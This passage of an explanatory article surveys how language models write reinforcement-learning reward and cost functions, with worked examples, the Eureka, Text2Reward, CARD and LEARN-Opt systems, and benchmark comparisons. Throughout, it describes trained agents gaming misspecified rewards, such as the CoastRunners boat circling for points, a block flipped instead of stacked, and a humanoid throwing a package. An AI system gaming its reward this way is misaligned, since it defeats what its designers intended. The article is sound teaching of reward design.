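# Can language models write reward and cost functions from domain knowledge, and how reliable are they?

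## What are reward and cost functions, and why ask a language model to write them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error rather than from being shown the right action. A programmer writes a reward function, which scores how well the agent is doing at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total score. The programmer can also add a cost function, which scores how unsafe or forbidden the agent's behaviour is at each step. Both functions are usually ordinary code. Since 2023, researchers have been asking large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write that code from a description of the task.

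### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen table. At each moment it is in some state, which includes the positions of its wheels and arm, where the cup is, and whether the gripper is closed around it. The robot takes an action, such as turning one joint by a degree. This changes the state slightly, the reward function returns a number, and the cycle repeats until the cup arrives or time runs out. The whole sequence is called an episode. The rule that picks an action in each state is the robot's policy, and training changes this policy.

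The training algorithm does not chase the next reward alone. As Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set it out, the goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the cup robot earns 10 points for delivering the cup and nothing otherwise, with γ at 0.99. A delivery at step 20 is then worth about 8.2 points and a delivery at step 60 about 5.5, so the faster policy scores higher even though the reward has no term for speed. "Expected" means averaged over many runs, because the same policy can turn out differently from run to run (the cup slips, someone moves the table).

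### A budget for harm, and a price

If there are also people and glassware in the kitchen, the programmer could subtract points from the reward for each collision, but would have to decide in advance how many points a broken glass is worth against a delivered cup. If the penalty is too small, the best policy is to break glasses on the way to the table, but if it is too large, the best policy may be to stand still.

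Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that guess with a limit. The programmer keeps the cost function separate, charging 1 for every collision, and sets a cost budget, the total expected cost that the agent may not exceed. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard statement:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

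The symbol π stands for the policy, J_R for its expected discounted reward, J_C for its expected discounted cost, and d for the budget. A task in this form is called a constrained Markov decision process, and it may have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. Without discounting, a robot that collides twice in half its episodes and never in the other half averages one collision per episode, which meets a budget of 1. An average limit is too loose for some uses, and *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists two stricter demands, a total cost of zero and a limit that holds with probability one.

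How does a training algorithm respect a budget? The most common method folds the cost back into the quantity to maximise, with an adjustable weight λ (lambda), the Lagrange multiplier:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments for this kind of training, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

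After each round of training, the algorithm usually updates λ by adding the overshoot, J_C − d, multiplied by a small step size, and it never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose the cup robot has a cost of 8 and a budget of 5, λ is 1, and the step size is 0.1. The new λ is 1.3. If the cost then drops to 3, λ falls by 0.2. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the process as running at two speeds, with the policy adapting quickly to the current λ while λ itself changes slowly. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method with the vehicle's measured power draw as the cost, so λ rises whenever the vehicle exceeds its power budget.

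In practice, the penalty weight does not always settle at the right value. Spoor and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight standard safety tasks and compared the simple update above with a more elaborate one that also reacts to the current size and trend of the overshoot. On one navigation task with a budget of 10, the simple update ended at an average cost of about 9 and the elaborate one at about 27. On another navigation task with a budget of 25, both stayed within the limit and the elaborate update earned more reward. So when a constrained agent misbehaves, the cause may be the cost function, the budget, or the way the algorithm set the penalty weight. Raising the weight also does not discourage a harm that the cost function does not count.

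### Reward shaping

An untrained robot waving its arm at random may never deliver a cup. If it is rewarded only for delivery, every policy it tries will then score zero, and it will have nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress to make the task easier to learn. For example, the programmer might give a small reward for approaching the cup and a slightly larger one for grasping it.

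Such bonuses can change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions where each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, these gains eventually exceed the 100 points for reaching the goal.

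The lecture's subject is the standard cure, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cup robot, Φ might be minus the distance to the cup in metres while the gripper is empty. The robot gains about one point for moving from three metres away to two, and loses about one point for moving back.

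Adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode shows why this is safe. Each intermediate state's potential is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel exactly. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the last state has potential zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. An ordinary bonus has no matching deduction, which is why the bicycle-riding agent could collect it repeatedly.

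*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential Φ is inaccurate or changes during training. However, Φ must be zero at the end of the episode. If dropping the cup and delivering it both ended the episode but had different potentials, the leftover term would change the total reward by a different amount in each case.

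A bad potential can slow learning down. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a common family of learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial guesses about how good each state is. The theorem is about the best possible policy, not the policy the agent has reached when the computing budget runs out.

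Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any added reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Riachi and colleagues found that published work on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used intermediate rewards that were not potential-based. Rewards written by language models generally aren't either. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that the functions their models wrote are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Even a bonus given only once, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, can change which policy scores highest, and a bonus given at every step can let an agent score higher by delaying the end of the task.

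### Why these functions are hard to write

Even without shaping, a reward function is hard to write, because a person's wish is usually vague ("bring me the cup, carefully") and the code has to return an exact number in every state the agent might reach, including states nobody thought of. Training then searches for the behavior that scores highest, which makes it good at finding misspecification, a mismatch between what the function rewards and what its author wanted.

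The classic case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a fast finish. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

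Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the boat's behavior to poor shaping: the targets gave a bonus for progress, and the bonus was not potential-based. They contrast it with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. No choice of potential would have helped, because the reward described the finished task wrongly and potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the original reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

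According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, designing a reward by hand also takes a lot of time and expertise, and a slight change in the task or the environment often means starting again.

### Why researchers turned to language models

Early work used the language model itself as the reward function. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user described the desired behaviour in a prompt, or gave a few examples of it, and GPT-3 evaluated the agent's behaviour throughout training. In all three tasks, the resulting agents did better than agents whose reward came from supervised learning.

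Asking for code instead saves time and money. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested each candidate reward for their tabletop robot tasks with 50 million steps of simulated training, spread over 2,048 copies of the environment. Consulting a language model at every step would be far too slow and expensive, whereas a reward function in code costs almost nothing to run once the model has written it. A person can also read and edit the code.

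*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives three reasons a language model might write reward and cost functions well: it has common-sense knowledge from training, it can write programs, and it can pick up a task from instructions and examples in the prompt. This combination is attractive because a person may have only the field knowledge or only the programming skill, like a doctor who knows what dangerous treatment looks like but can't program, or an engineer who programs but knows no medicine. A language model has read a good deal about both subjects, and it can also use domain knowledge (facts about the field) that the user puts into the prompt.

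Two years before this line of work took off, Riachi and colleagues argued that human designers need domain knowledge to design rewards but can still misspecify them, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's experience. A human designer or a language model can therefore understand the goal perfectly and still be unable to tell what an agent trained on a given function will do.

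So "does it work?" is really three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

- **Does the code run?** A function may contain a syntax error or refer to a variable that the simulator does not have. A computer can check this in seconds.
- **Does training succeed?** *Eureka* (2023), an influential system for generating reward code, rests on the observation that a model's first attempt may not run and, even when it does, may train a poor policy. Answering this takes a full training run and a fitness score, a measure of the trained policy that is separate from the reward.
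- **Does the function express what its author wanted?** The fitness score cannot settle this, since it too is only a formula that somebody chose.

A robot can meet a benchmark's success measure without doing what its designers wanted. Lee and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with a reward function from the Eureka method threw the package to the target instead, which counted as success on the benchmark.

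Anyone can see a thrown package on video, but in medicine it is hard to tell even whether training succeeded. Riachi and colleagues note that trying out a new policy on patients is often infeasible or unethical, so researchers have to estimate its value from records of what doctors did. GPT-4 wrote a cost function for sepsis treatment under these conditions.

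## How does a language model turn domain knowledge into a reward function?

Researchers have tried three ways of using a language model to produce rewards. The model can judge the agent's behaviour during training, fill in a template that engineers have written, or write the whole reward function as code, as *Eureka* and the newer systems do.

### The model as judge

In each query, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective, a text version of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether that behaviour met the objective. A small program converted a yes to 1 and a no to 0, and the training algorithm used that number as the reward.

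One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The agent played the second player and had to learn a user's preference, such as rejecting any offer below 30 percent. The prompt contained either ten labelled examples or a single example with a short explanation, but never stated the rule itself. The single explained example was enough for GPT-3 to judge new offers accurately. When the researchers removed the explanation, accuracy fell by 32 percent on average.

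This method suits objectives that are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as being a "versatile" negotiator. However, it produces no code to read, and repeated queries to the model become expensive. For two of the three tasks, Kwon and colleagues saved money by collecting GPT-3's answers in batches and reusing them. Reusing answers works for a test set of 50 offers, but it would rarely help with a robot arm, which almost never passes through exactly the same state twice.

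### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 in two stages to control a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand. In the first stage, GPT-4 turned the user's instruction into a description of the motion by completing a form. The form for the four-legged robot had blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the direction it should face, and how high to lift each foot. In the second stage, GPT-4 translated the completed form into calls to functions that the engineers had already written. Those calls set the parameters of a fixed formula:

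R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the gap between some quantity and its target, n turns the gap into a number that is never negative (here by squaring it), and wᵢ is a weight. Suppose the target torso height is 0.65 metres and the torso is at 0.3. The gap is 0.35, its square is about 0.12, and with a weight of 1 the robot loses 0.12 points at that step. The engineers set the default weights, while GPT-4 set the targets and could switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

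Without the form, GPT-4 often responded to "open the drawer" with a reward for an open drawer but none for moving the hand to the handle. The form has a line for where the palm should go, so the model had to specify this.

In this system, a planner works out a new sequence of actions at every step to maximise the reward, rather than producing a policy. Users can therefore watch the result immediately and ask for changes. This design limits flexibility because the model cannot reward anything the engineers did not foresee, the formula cannot change partway through a task, and every new type of robot needs its own form.

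### Writing the code

The third method drops the formula and asks for a complete function. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, gave GPT-4 a description of the robot and its surroundings in the style of Python code, with the type of each variable and comments such as "in meters". They added a list of the parts that a reward for handling objects typically has, some tips, the task in a sentence, and the exact form of the function they wanted back. An invented prompt on the same plan, for the cup-fetching robot, might read:

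```
Task: Carry the cup from the table to the tray without spilling.

Variables:
  gripper_to_cup   float, metres
  cup_to_tray      float, metres
  holding_cup      True or False
  cup_tilt         float, degrees from upright
  action           seven joint commands, each from -1 to 1

A full cup spills when it tilts more than 20 degrees. The cup counts as delivered when it is within 0.05 metres of the tray's centre, and delivery ends the episode.

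Write a Python function:
  compute_reward(gripper_to_cup, cup_to_tray, holding_cup, cup_tilt, action)
It must return a single number.
```

The task text states the goal, and the list of variables limits the model to things the simulator can measure. For example, if the simulator does not track the liquid, the function cannot penalise a spill directly and has to use the cup's tilt instead. The facts supply thresholds that the model would otherwise have to guess. The last lines fix the function's name, inputs and output (its signature) so that the training program can call it.

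The prompt needs to specify units. If the simulator reports tilt in radians and the prompt doesn't say so, the model may penalize tilt above 20, as if the unit were degrees. Tilt from upright never exceeds about 3.14 radians, so the code would run without an error but never apply the penalty.

A model might answer with this (also invented):

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_to_cup, cup_to_tray, holding_cup, cup_tilt, action):
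    reward = -0.5 * gripper_to_cup
    if holding_cup:
        reward += 1.0 - 0.5 * cup_to_tray
    if cup_tilt > 20:
        reward -= 2.0
    if holding_cup and cup_to_tray < 0.05:
        reward += 10.0
    reward -= 0.01 * sum(a * a for a in action)
    return reward
```

- The first term takes away half a point for every metre between the gripper and the cup, which draws the arm towards the cup.
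- The second pays 1 point per step for holding the cup, minus half a point for every metre still to go.
- The third takes away 2 points at every step where the cup tilts past the spilling angle. A designer who wanted a firm limit on spills could move this term into a separate cost function.
- The fourth pays 10 points for delivery.
- The last charges a little for large joint commands, which discourages jerky movement.

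The function has a serious flaw, even though every line looks reasonable. A robot that holds the cup still, 10 centimetres from the tray, earns 0.95 points per step. Delivering the cup earns about 11 points and ends the episode, so without discounting, the robot earns more by holding the cup there for twelve steps.

### From code to a trained policy

The first test is to run the function in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do no harm. Xie and colleagues sent any error message back to GPT-4, which tried again until the code ran. This cut the share of functions with errors from 10 percent to almost zero. The test would miss the hovering flaw, because that function runs without errors.

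The second test is a training run, which took between half an hour and ten hours for each policy in the experiments. A person then watched videos of the trained robot and described what was wrong, without seeing the code. That description went into the next prompt along with the old function. For example, an instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down did not specify which way up. The user could reply that the torso should be the other way round, and GPT-4 wrote a new function that produced the behavior the user wanted.

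Xie and colleagues also tried adding an example to the prompt, a tested function for the most similar task in their library. This often helped. When lifting a cube, for instance, GPT-4 divided the task into clear stages (approach, grasp, lift) if it had an example, but tended to add all the terms together if it didn't. An example could also make the function worse. On a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the term for how far the door had moved when given an example, and the robot learned more slowly.

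### The reward design problem

Watching videos does not scale to hundreds of candidate functions, so automated systems need a number to compare them by. *Eureka* borrows a definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2010), who described reward design as a search for the function r that maximises

F(T(r))

T is the training algorithm, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. F is the fitness score of that policy. For a humanoid robot that should run as fast as possible, F is the distance it gains. For many robot-hand tasks, F is 1 if the hand succeeds and 0 if it fails.

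F scores only the behaviour that training produces, not the code itself, so a strange-looking function can score higher than a sensible-looking one. Which function scores highest also depends on T, including the settings of the training algorithm, and no formula shows which edit to the code would raise the score.

On hard tasks, using F itself as the reward instead of searching for one brings back the problem that reward shaping is meant to solve. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports that agents trained directly on the fitness score succeeded 10.4 percent of the time across 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 45.9 percent for agents trained on human-written rewards.

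### Eureka's loop

*Eureka* searches for a good r by trial and error, in these steps:

1. **Context.** A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description, and some general advice on writing rewards. It gets no worked examples and no template.
2. **Generation.** GPT-4 writes 16 candidate functions independently of each other. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran.
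3. **Training.** Each working candidate gets one training run.
4. **Selection.** The fitness score picks the best candidate of the round.
5. **Feedback.** The code of that candidate goes back to GPT-4 with statistics from its training run, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

Each search lasts five rounds, with 16 candidate functions per round, and the system keeps the best function from any round. It repeats the search five times from scratch, so one task can use up to 400 candidates. The system then tests the final function in five new training runs, because one good run might be luck. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

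The statistics in step 5 are the most original part. Each function has to return its total reward and the value of each term. The system records these values and the fitness score at regular intervals during training, then reports the highest, lowest and average of each. The prompt includes advice on reading them. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent is not learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should shrink it.

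For the hovering robot, the statistics would show the reward for holding the cup rising to about 0.95 per step while the delivery bonus stayed at zero. The fitness score alone would not distinguish this robot from one that never found the cup, because both would score zero. When the researchers removed the statistics for individual terms and sent back only the fitness score, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 candidates produced better functions than 32 first attempts.

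The fitness score F for each task came from the benchmarks, not from GPT-4. Anyone who wants to use this loop in a new field has to supply F first.

### Stated and recalled knowledge

The knowledge in a generated function can come from the user's prompt or from the model's training. Yu and colleagues relied on both. Their prompt gave the height of the robot's torso, about 0.3 metres on four feet and 0.65 metres standing upright. One of their test instructions was to head towards the sun early in the morning. The prompt listed the four compass directions but did not mention where the sun rises, so that fact had to come from GPT-4's training.

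Anyone can check stated knowledge by reading the prompt, but recalled knowledge appears only in the finished function, as a term or a number with no source. In the invented cup function, the 20 degrees and the 0.05 metres come from the prompt, but the penalty for large joint commands does not. The weights (0.5, 2.0, 10.0 and 0.01) are harder to classify as stated or recalled, since no textbook specifies how much a spilled drink should count against a delivered one. The model has to make them up, and their values determine whether the robot delivers the cup or hovers.

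It is often impossible to tell from the code alone whether part of a reward function came from the prompt or from the model's training. Many of the functions in *Text2Reward* penalise large actions, which Xie and colleagues had asked for by listing "regularization of the robot's action" in the prompt among the usual parts of a reward. Without the prompt, the penalty looks like a habit GPT-4 picked up in training.

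Language models add reward terms that nobody asked for, most likely because they write what plausibly comes next. In published code, a line that rewards approaching an object is often followed later by a penalty for jerky movement. The task description also leaves gaps that the model has to fill. An instruction like "without spilling" does not specify how fast the arm may move or whether it should stop at the end.

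Prompts can encourage or discourage this. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its best judgement when it was unsure of a value. For the robot arm, they also told it not to add actions that were not in the plan, "such as stopping the robot". Such a specific rule suggests that GPT-4 had been adding such actions.

*Eureka* prints an example of an added term, from a function for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In revising the function, GPT-4 introduced a penalty for letting the object spin too fast, although neither the task description nor the general advice sets a speed limit. The idea is sensible, because a fast-spinning object is likely to overshoot. The formula is not. Once the speed ω passes 0.5, the function subtracts

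0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

The penalty is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5, where it is almost 0.2. It shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.016 at a speed of 1.0 and about 0.001 at 1.5. An agent can therefore avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster.

The exponential probably comes from the prompt, which recommends exponentials to keep rewards within a fixed range. That works for a term that should grow as an error shrinks, but it reverses a penalty. The statistics would not clearly show the mistake, because a wildly spinning object and a nearly still one both produce a penalty close to zero.

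Adding more knowledge to the prompt does not always help. *Design Structure Matrix Modularization with Large Language Models* (Jiang and Luo, 2026) tested how well models divide engineered systems into modules. On the two largest systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions were 5.4 and 3.6 percent worse when it was told what the parts were, though the same information helped GPT-5.2 on both.

### What newer systems change

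Recent systems keep the basic loop of writing, training and revising, but change how the language model produces each candidate reward function. For example, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a long task into short, simple subtasks so that the model writes guidance for one stage at a time.

Another approach is to use the model's recalled knowledge deliberately. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) does this to design a reward for satellites that relay data and must choose which satellite to send it to next. One version of the system uses GPT-5.4 and another uses Claude Opus 4.6. The model first drafts a reward from what it knows about routing, without a list of the simulator's variables, so that the available variables don't narrow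 the design too early. A second copy of the model then tries to turn the draft into code. If the simulator lacks a variable and the second copy cannot calculate it from others, it reports what is missing and the first copy revises the draft.

The reward function that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ranks the chosen satellite against the others within reach, for example on data rate, whereas the expert's mainly combines distance, queues and fixed bonuses or penalties for special events.

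The search stopped once a candidate delivered more data than the expert's reward in a very short training run, which happened by the third round. In a longer test without further learning, the two selected functions delivered 1,324 and 1,410 megabits per second, against 1,452 for the expert's. These gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, so they do not establish that the expert's function is better, but the results do show that winning a short test is weak evidence of a better function. The stopping rule also required an expert's reward for comparison, which a new field may not have.

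Mo tries to find the doubtful parts of a function before spending much computing time on it. The system, Chain of Uncertain Rewards, asks the model for several versions of each term and compares them in two ways: how similar the code is as text, and how similar it is in meaning according to CodeBERT, a model trained on programming languages. Each term then gets an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity in meaning)

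If the versions of a speed term score 0.4 on text and 0.9 on meaning, U is 0.1, and the system treats the term as settled. If they score 0.3 and 0.5, U is 0.5, and the model writes alternatives until the system can pick the most consistent one.

In the second step, Mo's system uses Bayesian optimisation, rather than the language model, to tune the numbers inside each term, such as weights and thresholds. This statistical method tries a few values, estimates from the results which others look promising, and tries those next. The system tunes each term separately, gives priority to the uncertain ones, and then adds the terms back together. In Mo's tests, using the uncertainty scores meant 20 percent fewer training iterations to reach the same performance, and Bayesian optimisation settled on good values 35 percent faster than asking the model for them.

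Tuning each term separately is risky because the terms trade off against each other once combined. In the cup example, the bonus for holding the cup is harmless if the delivery bonus is 1,000 but ruinous if it is 10, and testing the holding term alone would not reveal this. The uncertainty score, U, can also miss errors because it measures only how consistent the model's outputs are. If the model wrote the same backwards penalty every time, U would be zero and would not prompt a revision.

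## How do generated rewards compare with rewards written by people?

In most comparisons, researchers train one agent on the model's reward function and another on a person's, using the same training algorithm, and rate both policies with the same fitness score. On simulated robots, the best generated functions usually match or beat the human ones, but a typical generated function does worse. The evidence from medicine is much weaker than that from robotics.

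### Simulated robots

The best-known result comes from *Eureka*, the system that writes, trains and revises batches of reward functions. Its tests covered 29 tasks. Nine, including walking, balancing and flying, came from the robot simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark where two simulated hands work together, for example to pass an object or turn a cup around. The researchers who designed the tasks had written a reward function for each. According to the abstract, the functions Eureka wrote with GPT-4 outperformed theirs on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average gain of 52 percent.

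The 83 percent seems to count ties as wins. In the detailed results, the generated functions matched or exceeded the human ones on all 9 Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which makes 24 of 29, or 83 percent. The size of the gain also depends on how poor the human function was. For the Isaac tasks, the researchers calculated a human-normalised score:

(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

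"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness score. If sparse training reaches a fitness of 2, the human-written function 6 and the generated function 8, the normalized score is 1.5, a gain of 50 percent. If the human-written function had reached only 3, the normalized score would be 6, a gain of 500 percent. A few weak human-written functions can therefore raise the average a lot.

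*Eureka* compared one human-written function per task with the best of up to 400 generated candidates. However, it left the benchmarks' training settings unchanged, which favoured the human functions. Even the best of GPT-4's first attempts scored below the human function on average, and generated functions surpassed it only after revision.

Smaller searches have also come close. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that the method of Xie and colleagues, which can produce a function in one attempt, matched or beat human rewards on 13 of 17 object-handling tasks. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that writes one function and revises it twice. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task,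 compared with about 663,000 for *Eureka*'s method.

CARD also avoids some training runs. After the first run, it keeps examples of successful and failed attempts. When GPT-4 revises the function, CARD checks whether the new version gives the successes a higher average reward per step than the failures. If it doesn't, CARD sends the function back to GPT-4 without another training run.

CARD performed comparably to or better than reward functions written by human experts on 10 of 12 tasks, such as unlocking a door and pushing a chair, and clearly better on 3. The researchers judged this from learning curves averaged over five training runs, so "comparable" is loose. On two tasks, a third round of revision made the results considerably worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, also found that the performance of earlier methods swung widely between rounds on 17 tasks. Their system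 keeps successful reward terms in a pool and goes back to the previous pool when a round fails.

CARD's check can miss a serious flaw. In the invented cup function, a robot that delivers the cup within ten steps averages well over 1 point per step, while one that hovers near the tray averages about 0.95, so the function would pass. But training maximises total reward, and over a long episode the hovering robot collects more.

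### The best candidate and the average one

*Eureka* needs the simulator's source code and a fitness score from the user. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to do without both in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and a written goal, such as making a four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible. The description includes the robot's actions, its sensor readings and the conditions that end an episode.

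LEARN-Opt uses a language model to write eight reward functions and trains a policy on each in a simulator. It then produces its own fitness score. One copy of the model proposes a way to measure success, and another turns the proposal into a program that ranks the candidates. The system builds three of these programs and combines their votes to pick a winner, and the model writes variations on it. The process repeats for five rounds.

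Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole search ten times on each of five tasks, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. They did the same with *Eureka*'s method. Then they retrained each winning function with four new random seeds, the starting points for a program's random choices, and scored the policies with measures they had defined by hand. The human-written reward for each task came with the simulator, Isaac Lab.

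| Task and measure | Human reward | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | *Eureka*, best of ten | *Eureka*, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 3.99 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
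| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error, × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 5.02 |

With either system, the best of ten generated functions beat the human reward on four of the five tasks, but the average was worse than the human reward on all five. These averages are more discouraging than they look because each of the ten functions was already the best of dozens of candidates in a search.

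The pattern held for most of the other models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3. All were inexpensive models from 2025, so a stronger model may well have a better average.

A little arithmetic explains how the best can look excellent when a single draw is poor. Let p be the share of candidates that train a good policy. The chance that n independent candidates include at least one good one is

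1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one candidate in five works. A single attempt then succeeds 20 percent of the time. All sixteen attempts in a batch fail with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03, so the batch contains a good function about 97 percent of the time. Even if only one in a hundred works, a search over 400 candidates will contain a good one about 98 percent of the time. (These figures are too optimistic if the model misreads the task in the same way every time, because then all the candidates fail together.)

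The formula gives only the chance that the batch contains a good function, and someone still has to find it. Suppose every good function passes a test, but so do a quarter of the bad ones. If 20 of 100 candidates are good, those 20 pass along with 20 of the 80 bad ones, so a function that passes has only a 50% chance of being good.

The LEARN-Opt results have this problem. The system picked the winner of each search with its own measures, but Cardenoso and Caarls used their hand-written measures to pick the best of the ten searches. Without such a measure, a user could not reliably have found the ant function that reached a speed of 8.07, and should expect a speed nearer 5.30. They also picked that function using the same four-seed results they report for it, so part of its lead may be luck.

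A version of the system with the hand-written measures built in from the start shows how much a good fitness score helps. For the ant, the average of ten searches rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as the human reward, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. Results also improved for the quadcopter, but the average barely changed for the cabinet and got worse for the pole.

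### Racing and satellites

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match a much stronger human reward without using a fitness score. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined that reward over time for GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players of the Gran Turismo games. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a deliberately vague task description and a list of the game's variables with comments, but no simulator code.

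Fully training a GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the system trains agents with only the most promising reward functions, and only for a fifth of the usual length. To choose these functions, it checks each new one against earlier judgements about which of two drives was better. A function that agrees with 80 of 100 judgements scores 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. After training, GPT-4.1 compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picks a winner. One of the researchers then watches the winner and writes comments for the next round.

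The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy. This is more impressive than beating a benchmark's default reward, but the test used only one car and one track, and a researcher guided each search. Ma and colleagues report finishing positions for all ten searches, the top five, and the best one. Their more detailed racing statistics cover only the top five, so a single search may do worse than those statistics suggest.

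In the satellite-routing study by Casas and colleagues, the two generated reward functions delivered somewhat less data than the expert's reward that came with the simulator, but the differences were within the spread between runs. Claude Opus 4.6's function was about level with the expert's on average delay (85.1 milliseconds, compared with 85.7) and route length (1.49 times as many hops as the shortest path, compared with 1.46). GPT-5.4's function was a little worse on both, at 88.4 milliseconds and 1.57 times as many hops.

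Reaching this near-tie took far fewer attempts than *Eureka* needed. GPT-5.4's function delivered the most data at most checkpoints during training, but it fell behind when the satellites moved over a longer period and the agents could no longer learn.

### Medicine

Robots and satellites have simulators, so researchers can see what a policy does. For patients, they have only records of what doctors did. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had several models write rewards for three decisions in intensive care:

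- fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis (7,501 patients)
- ventilator settings for respiratory failure (2,168 patients)
- the dose of continuous dialysis for kidney failure (857 patients).

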